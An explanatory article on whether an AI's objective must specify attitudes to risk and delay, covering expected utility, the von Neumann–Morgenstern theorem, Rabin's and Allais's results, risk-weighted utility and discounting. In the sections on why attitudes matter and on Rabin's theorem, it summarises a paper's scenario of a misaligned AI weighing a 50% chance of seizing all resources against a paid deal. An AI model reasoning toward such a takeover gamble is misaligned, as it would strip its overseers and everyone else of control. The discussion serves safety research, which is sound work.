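# Risk and Time-Preference Attitudes in Specifying AI Objectives

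## What are risk attitudes and time preferences, and why do they matter for an AI's objective?

A risk attitude is how an agent weighs a gamble against a sure result, given what it would get in each case. A time preference is how much less (or more) an agent values a result because it comes later. Economists and philosophers developed both ideas with people in mind, but they also matter for designing AI systems, because a system that acts on someone's behalf has to choose among options whose results are uncertain or delayed. Its designers give it an objective, such as a score to maximise. People disagree about whether that objective must state how the system treats risk and delay, or whether a suitable value for each outcome already settles both.

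Suppose that two AI assistants look after small sums of money for their users. Both rank $100 above $40, and $40 above $0. Each can have $40 for sure, or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $50 on average. The bold assistant takes the flip and the cautious assistant takes the $40. They agree about the coin and about which sums are better than which, and they still act differently. (The choice comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, which argues that developers should train AIs to take the $40.)

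Two assistants can also differ in how they treat delay. Any assistant that likes money will prefer $110 to $100 if both sums arrive on the same day. But if the choice is between $100 today and $110 in a year, a patient assistant will wait for the $110 and an impatient one will take the $100.

### Outcomes, gambles and utility

An outcome is a result that an agent may care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors include in an outcome every fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her. On this view, "$40" is strictly shorthand for her whole fortune with $40 added. A gamble assigns a probability, a number between 0 and 1, to each of several outcomes. The coin flip assigns 0.5 to $100 and 0.5 to $0.

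A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the utility function. According to expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent should pick the option for which this average is highest.

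A ranking alone doesn't give enough information to use the formula. If $0, $40 and $100 get the numbers 0, 1 and 3, the flip averages 1.5, which is more than the 1 for the sure $40. If they get 0, 2 and 3, the flip still averages 1.5, but the sure $40 is now worth 2. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking that the two assistants share. Numbers that represent only an order are called ordinal utilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) warns against comparing their expectations for this reason.

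The formula needs a scale on which the distances between outcomes are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed building one from choices between gambles. The worst outcome, $0, is given a utility of 0 and the best, $100, a utility of 1. The utility of $40 is then the chance of winning $100 (with nothing otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure $40. If that chance is 40% for the bold assistant and 63% for the cautious one, $40 has a utility of 0.4 for the first and 0.63 for the second. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 for both, so the bold assistant maximises expected utility on its own scale by taking the flip, and the cautious one does so by taking the $40. This kind of scale is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

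The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. An experimenter can find it by raising the sure amount until the agent stops choosing the gamble. If the bold assistant's utility rises linearly with dollars, its certainty equivalent for the flip is $50. The cautious assistant's figure of 0.63 fits a utility equal to the square root of the dollar amount (leaving aside any money it already holds). The flip then has an expected utility of 5, half the square root of 100, which is also the utility of a sure $25. The cautious assistant's certainty equivalent is therefore $25, so it prefers the sure $40 to the flip.

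An agent is risk-neutral when its certainty equivalent for a gamble equals the gamble's average payoff, risk-averse when it is lower, and risk-seeking when it is higher. Neutrality is itself a risk attitude, so a system that judges gambles by their average dollar payoff has a risk attitude even if nobody thought about it.

A low certainty equivalent can have more than one cause. On the square-root scale, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) use certainty equivalents to measure the attitudes of language models, but they caution that the measure mixes this effect with a preference for certainty. A person who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may want the certainty, or she may have no use for the large sum. The researchers consider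 the two conceptually distinct, although economic models often combine them in a single parameter.

One way to separate risk attitudes from diminishing marginal utility is to imagine payoffs in utility itself, so that diminishing marginal utility cannot explain a preference between bets. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips of this kind. One adds 10 units of utility on heads and subtracts 1 on tails. The other adds 1,000,010 on heads and subtracts 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected utility maximiser must be indifferent between them. Clatterbuck and her co-authors think nearly everyone would treat them as very different bets. Decision theorists disagree about whether someone who avoids the larger bet has an attitude to risk that her utilities don't capture, or has only reported her utilities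 wrongly.

### Delay and discounting

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) is a standard review of intertemporal choices, which trade off good and bad results at different times. The simplest way to describe an agent's time preference is a discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), which multiplies a result's weight for each step of delay. For example, an assistant might choose between $100 now and $110 in a year. A patient assistant with a yearly factor of 0.95 values the $110 at $104.50 today, so it waits. An impatient one with a factor of 0.85 values it at $93.50, so it takes the $100. The two options are equal at a factor of about 0.91 (100 divided by 110). A factor of exactly 1, under which delay makes no difference, is also a time preference.

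These calculations treat a dollar as one unit of value whenever it arrives. In practice, an agent might take the $100 today for reasons other than the delay itself. It may doubt that the $110 will ever come, which is a matter of risk, or it may expect to be richer next year and need the money less. Frederick and colleagues stress that time preference itself must be distinguished from these other influences, and they report that the discount rates implied by people's choices vary enormously across studies.

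### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. Its vocabulary already contains places for both attitudes. A policy is the agent's way of acting: a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each possible action. A reward function is the rule that gives the system a number at each step. The return is the total of those rewards along one run, usually with later rewards discounted:

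G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted return.

The word "expected" in that goal affects how the agent treats risk, and "discounted" affects how it treats delay. Suppose a designer gives the bold assistant one point of reward per dollar and nothing else. The flip averages 50 points and the sure sum gives 40, so a well-trained agent flips the coin. A designer who wants the agent to take the $40 has to change either the points (using the square root of the dollars would work) or the instruction to average them. Many researchers think the standard form can express any goal, because they accept the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward.

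### Why the attitudes matter

An AI's attitude to risk hardly matters when it is handling a choice over $40, but it matters more as the AI becomes more capable. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that has ended up with a goal its developers did not intend and that believes it has a 50% chance of seizing control of all resources. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better choice. If it has the same goal but is risk-averse enough, a modest payment can suffice, provided that the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover. The paper proposes training AIs to be averse to gambles over resources such as money and computing power, whatever they turn out to value in the end.

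Risk attitudes also matter in everyday tasks, now that AI systems carry these out for users with little supervision. Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as highly as a mediocre one that does, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one, so it has the higher expected value. Nate takes the chance, but Kate prefers to be safe and books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their values and the odds would choose the same restaurant for both, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

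### Two questions and three candidate answers

Risk attitudes and time preferences raise two questions about an AI's objective that are easy to confuse. The specification question is whether a designer must state how the system should treat risk and delay, or whether it is enough to say how good each outcome is. The learning question is what attitudes toward risk and delay a trained system has when nobody specified any. Engineers can answer the learning question by measurement, but measurement alone will not settle the specification question, because it is partly about what it means to value an outcome.

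One possible answer is that the attitudes follow from the outcome values. On this view, the cautious assistant takes the $40 because $40 is worth 0.63 as much to it as $100, and a designer who gets that number right doesn't need to specify anything else about coin flips. Likewise, Kate values the two restaurants differently from Nate because she cares more about the reliability of the one that takes bookings. Clatterbuck and her co-authors mention this reply to their own example, though they do not favour it. The same argument can be made about delay. Having $100 now and having it next year are different situations with different uses for the money, and once the values reflect those uses, a separate discount factor would be unnecessary.

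Another answer is that the attitudes are extra parameters, which a designer must set in addition to the values. On this view, Nate and Kate really do have the same values and beliefs, and differ only in their approach to risk. The discount factor in the formula for the return is such a parameter for delay. For risk, some decision theorists have proposed rules such as risk-weighted expected utility, which transforms probabilities as well as outcomes.

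Much of the disagreement between these two answers comes from an older disagreement about what utility is. Some theorists think utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire. They can sensibly ask whether the cautious assistant's 0.63 measures only how good $40 is or also includes a dislike of gambling. Others think utility is only a convenient summary of an agent's preferences, so the 0.63 can't be separated into those two parts.

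The last possibility is that the training method fixes the attitudes by accident. A designer may choose a discount factor below 1 only because it keeps the return finite over an endless run when rewards are bounded. But a factor of 0.99 per step also makes a reward 100 steps away count for about 37% of an immediate one, so she may have set the agent's patience without meaning to. Attitudes to risk can also arise from the agent's circumstances. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines agents that must keep within a budget to survive, and derives conditions under which they depart from risk-neutral choices. (Its definitions differ slightly from the usual ones, which depend on the shape of the utility function.) In the coin-flip example, two agents may value every dollar equally and still have reason to choose differently. An agent that needs $30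 to stay in operation has reason to take the sure $40, while one that needs $60 has reason to flip the coin even if heads pays only $70, for an average of $35.

Evidence from language models gives some reason to take the accidental route seriously. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral than older ones, but that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than its contemporaries. They conclude that making models larger does not inevitably make them risk-neutral, which leaves the cause of neutrality unclear.

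This last answer is compatible with either of the others. Someone may think that risk and delay need their own parameters and also that developers currently leave those parameters to chance. Even if values settle everything, a system still has to learn the right ones. Choices between sure outcomes, such as $100 over $40 and $40 over $0, show only how people rank those outcomes. Without a further assumption, they don't determine whether the utility of $40 is 0.4 or 0.63.

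## Does the value of outcomes settle how an agent should treat risk?

The cautious assistant's figure of 0.63 for $40 came from its choices between gambles, but it isn't obvious that choices can always be turned into numbers this way. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that an agent meets all four exactly when it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Whether the values of outcomes settle how an agent should treat risk depends largely on whether those values are this function's utilities or numbers of some other kind.

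### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem covers gambles with known probabilities, including gambles whose prizes are further gambles. Its four conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
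- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the same chance of some third thing, C, is mixed into both.

The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though many of them think no gamble between death and gaining $10 could be worth taking. An objective that forbids any chance of killing an innocent person, whatever else is at stake, violates the axiom. Such a rule is hard to follow because very many acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone.

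Independence is the most disputed of the four. Suppose the cautious assistant prefers $40 to the coin flip for $100. Now suppose it receives the option it picks only if a die shows a six, and otherwise gets nothing. Independence requires it to pick the $40 again, since its choice matters only if the die shows a six.

The proof constructs the utility function as follows. By continuity, some chance of $100 is as good as a sure $40, and for the cautious assistant that chance is 63%. By independence, either can replace the other in any larger gamble, so a 50% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing is as good as a 31.5% chance of $100. Any gamble over $0, $40 and $100 reduces in the same way to a single chance of $100, and the assistant prefers the gamble that reduces to the highest chance. That chance is the probability-weighted average of the sums' utilities.

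The resulting scale is unique apart from its arbitrary unit and zero point. Squaring the numbers 0, 0.63 and 1, for instance, gives 0, about 0.4 and 1. This keeps the ranking of the three sums but turns the cautious assistant into the bold one. The curvature of the agent's utility function therefore represents its attitude to gambles over money. If the curve flattens as the money increases (is concave), the agent is risk-averse. If it is straight, the agent is risk-neutral, and if it steepens, the agent is risk-seeking.

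Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed little about what these numbers measure. They said they had practically defined utility as whatever can legitimately be averaged. The theorem does not establish that 0.63 measures how much the assistant wants $40 or how much good the money would do.

### What a designer still has to add

An outcome value is a number for how good a result is when it is certain and undated. If a designer's outcome values are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, then she has already settled how the system treats risk, and anything she added would count the same attitude twice. But designers seldom start with such utilities. They usually have a quantity such as dollars, lives saved, a welfare rating or a score on a task, and a further function must turn that quantity into utility:

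u(x) = φ(v(x))

The designer has v(x) but still needs the transformation φ (phi). Suppose an AI system at a rescue service can either save 40 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 or nobody. If φ is a straight line, the system gambles. If φ is the square root, it saves the 40. The number of lives saved in each outcome doesn't depend on φ.

The same gap appears with task scores. A coding assistant might have to choose between a small fix that is certain to raise the share of passed tests to 80% and a rewrite that is equally likely to bring it to 100% or 65%. The rewrite averages 82.5%, so the assistant will attempt it if φ is linear.

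### Measuring the curvature

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt independently proposed the standard measure of risk aversion in the 1960s. At wealth w it is

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

where u′ is the slope of the utility function (the utility of one more dollar) and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility, so every version of the same von Neumann–Morgenstern scale gives the same A. For small gambles, the certainty equivalent falls short of the average payoff by about half of A times the variance.

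Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is the case in which A is the same at every level of wealth. Its utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

and the constant α is the Arrow–Pratt measure. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which recommends this form as a training target, uses α = 0.01 per dollar as its running example. With that figure, and starting from nothing, $100 has a utility of 0.632, so the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.316. That is also the utility of a sure $38, and the agent takes the $40 by a narrow margin. (The approximation for small gambles gives $37.50.) The unit matters here. For an account kept in cents, the same attitude needs an α of 0.0001.

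The square-root scale, by contrast, has an Arrow–Pratt measure of 1/(2w), which shrinks as the agent gets richer. An assistant with no other money values the flip at $25. If it already holds $10,000 and applies the square root to its total wealth, it values the flip at $49.94 and is almost risk-neutral. The CARA agent values the flip at $38 in both situations. A designer who asks only for "some risk aversion" therefore hasn't specified how the system will treat risk as its balance grows.

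### What does utility measure?

Caution about money can come from diminishing marginal utility or from a dislike of gambling, and expected utility theory has to represent both with a curved utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a miser who likes each dollar exactly as much as the one before, but wouldn't trade a guaranteed sum for a gamble unless the gamble was very valuable. His utility function has to be curved too, even though extra dollars don't lose value for him.

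Choices between gambles reveal only the combination of φ and v. A square-root utility could come from a square-root v and a linear φ, or from a linear v and a square-root φ. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether these descriptions really differ.

The argument became prominent through a theorem about social welfare. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that a society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the society and all its members obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are. He took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum need not measure welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. If each person's welfare is the square of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility,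 for example, Harsanyi's theorem still holds but the society isn't utilitarian, because adding up utilities means adding up the square roots of people's welfare, which favours an equal distribution over an unequal one with the same total.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome called the claim that would close this gap Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expectation of her good is at least as high. This makes φ a straight line by definition of what is good for her, so all her risk aversion about money comes from each extra dollar doing her less good. Broome found the hypothesis plausible, partly because it is unclear what else could give amounts of good a meaning. When someone judges that one benefit is twice as large as another, she may just be judging how the two would weigh against each other in a gamble.

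Sceptics need a way to measure value without using gambles. One candidate, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Franz Alt's 1936 construction, which relies on comparing differences in value. For example, someone might be asked whether going from $0 to $40 is a greater improvement than going from $40 to $100. If her answers place $40 at 0.4 of the way from $0 to $100 in value, and her choices between gambles place it at 0.63, then φ is not linear for her. A defender of Bernoulli's hypothesis will doubt that her answers about improvements measure anything.

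A designer can't avoid this dispute if her values come from people's ratings of outcomes. The ratings may accurately record how good people think each outcome is, but averaging them over a gamble assumes Bernoulli's hypothesis, and the ratings are no evidence for it.

### Rabin's theorem

Curvature alone also explains everyday caution poorly. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that, for any concave utility function of wealth, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. An agent that refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

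The reason is that the effects of small refusals compound. If an agent refuses the flip, gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would remove, so each dollar gained is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. If it refuses at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with each additional $210. By the time the agent is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was, so even an enormous prize adds little utility.

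CARA makes the effect easy to calculate. Utility can never exceed 1, so an agent with α = 0.01 refuses any even bet on which it could lose $70, no matter how much it could win. *Risk-Averse AIs* also describes an agent with a much smaller α of 0.000001, which is almost indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. That agent will risk $70 for a large prize, but it will also accept the coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, so it shows no noticeable caution over everyday sums. Rabin's result counts against the theory when it is applied to people, but the extreme caution is useful for Forethought's purposes because an AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything.

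The theorem depends on the agent refusing the small bet across a wide range of wealth levels, and a person might refuse it only in her present circumstances. Some economists reply that utility could apply to gains and losses instead of total wealth. The theorem would then not apply, but the same final fortune could have different utilities depending on where the agent started, which many of their colleagues regard as a departure from expected utility theory. An engineer faces the same choice when she decides whether a utility function should take an account's whole balance as input or only the change that the current task makes.

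### Choices that no utility function fits

So far, some utility function has been able to represent each attitude, even if it misdescribed the reasons. Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in 1953 for which this is impossible. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, of which one will be drawn:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
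| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people choose the sure million from the top two options, and many of the same people choose the 10% chance of $5 million from the bottom two. To see why these choices conflict, let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of h. Preferring the sure million requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1h, which means 0.1h < 0.11. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.1h > 0.11, so no value of h fits both choices.

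These choices violate independence. The upper and lower pairs are identical on tickets 1 to 11. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so by the axiom they shouldn't affect her choice. For someone who makes Allais's choices, they do. When those tickets pay a million, ticket 1 is the only way to end up with nothing, but when they pay nothing, she will probably end up with nothing anyway, and one more losing ticket hardly changes her prospects.

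The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this pattern to most people, but *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) cites lower figures. In two experiments that MacCrimmon published in 1968, about 40% of the subjects made Allais's choices. A larger share, 80% in one experiment and about 50% in the other, thought a written defence of Allais's choices was more logical than a defence of the choices that fit expected utility.

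The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: giving up expected utility theory, calling the choices irrational, or redescribing the options so that the choices no longer conflict with the theory. Those who call the choices irrational often argue that such preferences can lead to losses over a series of decisions, an argument that needs separate treatment. The other two responses differ in what they require an objective to contain.

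### Weighting probabilities as well as outcomes

John Quiggin proposed a rule in 1982 that permits Allais's choices, and Buchak later generalised it into risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement in turn:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an unlikely improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, and the agent is risk-avoidant. Economists call such rules rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on its position in the ranking.

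With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sums and r(p) = p², Allais's options come out as follows:

- The sure million scores 1.
- The mixed gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901.
- The 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

The agent therefore takes the sure million in one choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other. Under ordinary averaging with the same utilities, the mixed gamble scores 1.09 and beats the sure million. This risk function gives Allais's pattern for any utility of $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99, not only the one used here.

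The rule also shows that different causes of caution can lead to the same valuations. An assistant that values every dollar equally and uses r(p) = p² will value a chance p of $100 at p² × 100 dollars. So will an assistant with square-root utility and ordinary averaging. Both value the coin flip at $25, and both find a 63% chance of $100 as good as a sure $40. The procedure for building a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale therefore assigns $40 a value of 0.63 for both, though only the second assistant values later dollars less. Their valuations differ when the worst result is better than nothing. For an even chance of $100 or $200, the square-root assistant's certainty equivalent is about $146 and the other's is $125.

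On this account, a designer has to supply a risk function r as well as a utility function u. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms determine a unique r, and a u that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. So r and u are separate in principle, but only on the assumption that the agent follows Buchak's rule.

The rule also has a practical drawback, because the designer has to decide which results count as final, and her decision can affect what the system does. Under expected utility, she can treat an uncertain intermediate result as final if she assigns it its average utility. Buchak acknowledges that this fails for risk-weighted utility. Suppose a gamble offers equal chances of $0, $90 and $180, with utility proportional to dollars and r(p) = p². Evaluated as a whole, the gamble is worth $50. If the assistant first combines the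 two lower results into a coin flip worth $22.50, then evaluates the gamble with $22.50 in their place, it gets $40.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg used this feature to challenge Buchak's treatment of Allais. They argued that a million dollars isn't a final outcome, because life with a million may still go well or badly. They modelled each sum as a bell curve of possible utilities, and found that once the curves are moderately wide, no risk function of the form p^x produces Allais's choices. Buchak replied that a million mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so its curve should be lopsided, and that p² can produce Allais's choices again with suitably lopsided curves, though she conceded that these shapes are speculative. Her other reply seems stronger. She argued that people who answer Allais's question are treating the million as simply good, and that her rule captures how they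 reason about it.

### Losses and worst cases

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose without recommending that they choose that way. In this theory, people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of about 2.25 in the 1992 estimates, and give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme results. Loss aversion can explain Rabin's bets without any curvature. Someone who counts each lost dollar as two will refuse to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for $2,500.

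Loss aversion could also explain Allais's choices. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that a guaranteed million comes to seem like something the chooser already has, so that ending up with nothing counts as a loss. Buchak agrees that this may be true of some people. She cites a 2003 study in which Oliver gave 38 people a version of Allais's choices with health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen showed the pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons that fit probability weighting, two gave reasons that fit a shifting reference point, and three mixed the two. The sample is far too small to estimate proportions, but the results suggest that the same pair of choices can have different causes in different people.

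Engineers and financial regulators often use a simpler measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result across a chosen share of the worst cases. For the coin flip on $100, the worst half of cases pay nothing, so CVaR at 50% is $0. The worst 60% include some in which the coin lands heads, which brings the average to about $17. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average of $50. Applied to utilities, CVaR is a special case of the rank-dependent rule, with a risk function that stays at zero until p is large enough and then rises in a straight line to 1.

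CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off. With a 5% cut-off, the agent values the mixed gamble in Allais's lottery at $800,000, because one of the five worst tickets pays nothing and the other four pay $1 million each, so it takes the sure $1 million. The other two options both score zero, so the agent is indifferent between a small chance of $1 million and a small chance of $5 million. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, is the extreme. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends Buchak's formula to infinite weights, so that it covers both maximin and maximax, the corresponding rule for best cases.

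### Redescribing the outcomes

The remaining response keeps expected utility and changes the list of outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a different experience from getting nothing from a lottery ticket that would probably have lost anyway. If the $0 in the mixed gamble is described as "nothing, when I could have had a million", it can have a lower utility than the other $0 outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. Broome and Richard Pettigrew, among other philosophers, have defended versions of this strategy.

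The redescription can be tested with the numbers used above. Suppose getting nothing with regret has a utility d lower than getting nothing without it. The mixed gamble then has an expected utility of 1.09 − 0.01d, which falls below that of the sure million only if d is greater than 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as gaining a million is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.3, any d above 2 is enough. Redescription therefore implies a minimum amount of regret, which for some utilities is hard to believe.

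A more general problem is that the strategy can make any behaviour count as consistent. An assistant that takes $40 over the flip on Mondays and the flip over $40 on Tuesdays is consistent if "$40 on a Monday" and "$40 on a Tuesday" are different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory is then effectively vacuous as a standard of rationality. An engineer could never show by testing that a system fails to maximise the expected value of outcomes, because some list of outcomes would always fit its behaviour.

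Defenders can restore some content by limiting which descriptions are allowed. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes the Monday assistant, but it relies on a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, which the utilities were supposed to capture. Defenders can also commit to a description in advance and test what it predicts. If regret explains Allais's choices, for instance, the pattern should weaken when somebody else decides and the person only receives the result.

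Describing outcomes partly by what could have happened instead also creates a technical problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs preferences over every mixture of the listed outcomes. If the list includes "nothing, when I could have had a million", the agent must also rank gambles that award this outcome where no million was ever available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this worry about preferences over impossible objects. Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson avoid part of the difficulty by using Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, in which agents value propositions, including propositions about what would have happened otherwise and what the chances were. Such an agent can care about a 50% chance of $100 in its own right, and need not value that chance half as much as the $100.

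Redescription therefore moves the attitude to risk into the outcome values, but those values then depend on more than the result. An AI system that computes its score from its final bank balance gives both kinds of zero the same score. To give it Allais's preferences in this way, a designer would have to let the score depend on the options the system turned down, and decide how many points to subtract for each missed million.

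## Does the value of outcomes settle how an agent should treat delay?

If "$110 today" and "$110 in a year" count as different outcomes, an agent can value them differently, and its values then include its patience. This is the redescription strategy again, but it is less controversial here because the date of a payment is plainly a fact about the payment, whereas regret over a missed million is not. Outcome values, however, are undated, so they give "$110" a single number, and someone still has to decide how a year's delay should affect it.

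### Whole histories and single events

An outcome can be an entire history, with a date for everything in it. For example, (100, 0) is a history in which a user receives $100 today and nothing in a year, and (0, 110) is one in which she receives nothing today and $110 in a year. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to gambles over such histories just as it does to gambles over sums of money. An agent that satisfies the theorem's four axioms has a utility for every history, so its designer does not need to add a separate rule about delay. The patient assistant assigns the higher utility to (0, 110), and the impatient one assigns it to (100, 0).

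Nobody can rate every possible history one by one, because there are too many. A payment of either $0 or $100 each day for a year allows more than 10¹⁰⁹ of them. Designers instead rate single events, such as a payment or a finished task, without regard to their date, and then need a rule for combining the ratings. Any such rule implies an attitude to delay, even if it only adds the ratings up.

### The discounted-utility model

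Paul Samuelson wrote down the standard rule in 1937:

U = u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are what the agent consumes at each date, u gives the value of that consumption regardless of date, and γ is the discount factor. The model takes u and γ as separate inputs, and u does not determine γ. Samuelson didn't offer the formula as a theory of good planning. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fiévet, 2022) argues that Samuelson's paper was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly.

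Tjalling Koopmans gave the model a foundation in 1960 by the method that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used for gambles. He began with preferences between endless streams of consumption and looked for conditions under which the discounted sum represents them. His own treatment had technical gaps, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later closed. In their version, two of the conditions carry most of the intuitive content:

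- Initial-tradeoff independence: an agent's preference between two plans for today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what follows, provided that the same things follow both.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same result, the agent ranks them as it would if that result dropped out and everything else came one step earlier.

A diner who likes variety violates initial-tradeoff independence. If fish is planned for the third night, she prefers fish then steak on the first two nights to steak then fish. If steak is planned, she prefers the opposite order. If her preferences satisfied this condition, stationarity and some technical requirements, her value for a stream of meals would be a sum with a separate term for each date.

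Stationarity is the axiom that forces a constant discount rate. Suppose an agent gives each date its own weight, w₀, w₁, w₂, …, and adds up the weighted values. Its choice between a gain today and a larger gain tomorrow depends on the ratio of w₁ to w₀. If an identical day is added to the start of both streams, the gains move to tomorrow and the day after, and the choice depends on the ratio of w₂ to w₁. Stationarity requires the same choice in both cases, whatever the sizes of the gains, so these two ratios and all later ones must equal a single number, γ. *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) identifies a stationarity condition as the key to the discounted model under uncertainty as well.

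HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls stationarity the most debatable of Koopmans's postulates. It implies that anyone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, and many people don't. Bleichrodt and his co-authors note that researchers use the axiom to falsify the model as well as to justify it. People can also have good reason to violate it when the units are dollars. If a user's rent is due on the thirtieth, a dollar on that day matters more than a dollar on the day before or after. The axiom is more plausible for a quantity that already reflects such needs, so a designer has to get u right before a constant γ makes sense.

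The axioms don't determine how much an agent discounts delayed outcomes. The theorem shows that the preferences of any agent that satisfies them determine a unique discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but that factor could be 0.5 for one agent and 0.999 for another.

### Growth and uncertainty

Pure time preference is economists' term for the part of discounting that remains after accounting for facts such as an expected rise in income.

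The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, combines pure time preference with the effect of growth:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra dollar of consumption loses weight, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. For a utility function of the form u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), an extra dollar is worth c^(−η). If consumption grows by a fraction g over the year, next year's dollar is worth (1 + g)^(−η) of this year's, which is close to 1 − ηg when growth is slow. Pure time preference takes off a further δ. (Governments use the same rule to choose discount rates for public projects.)

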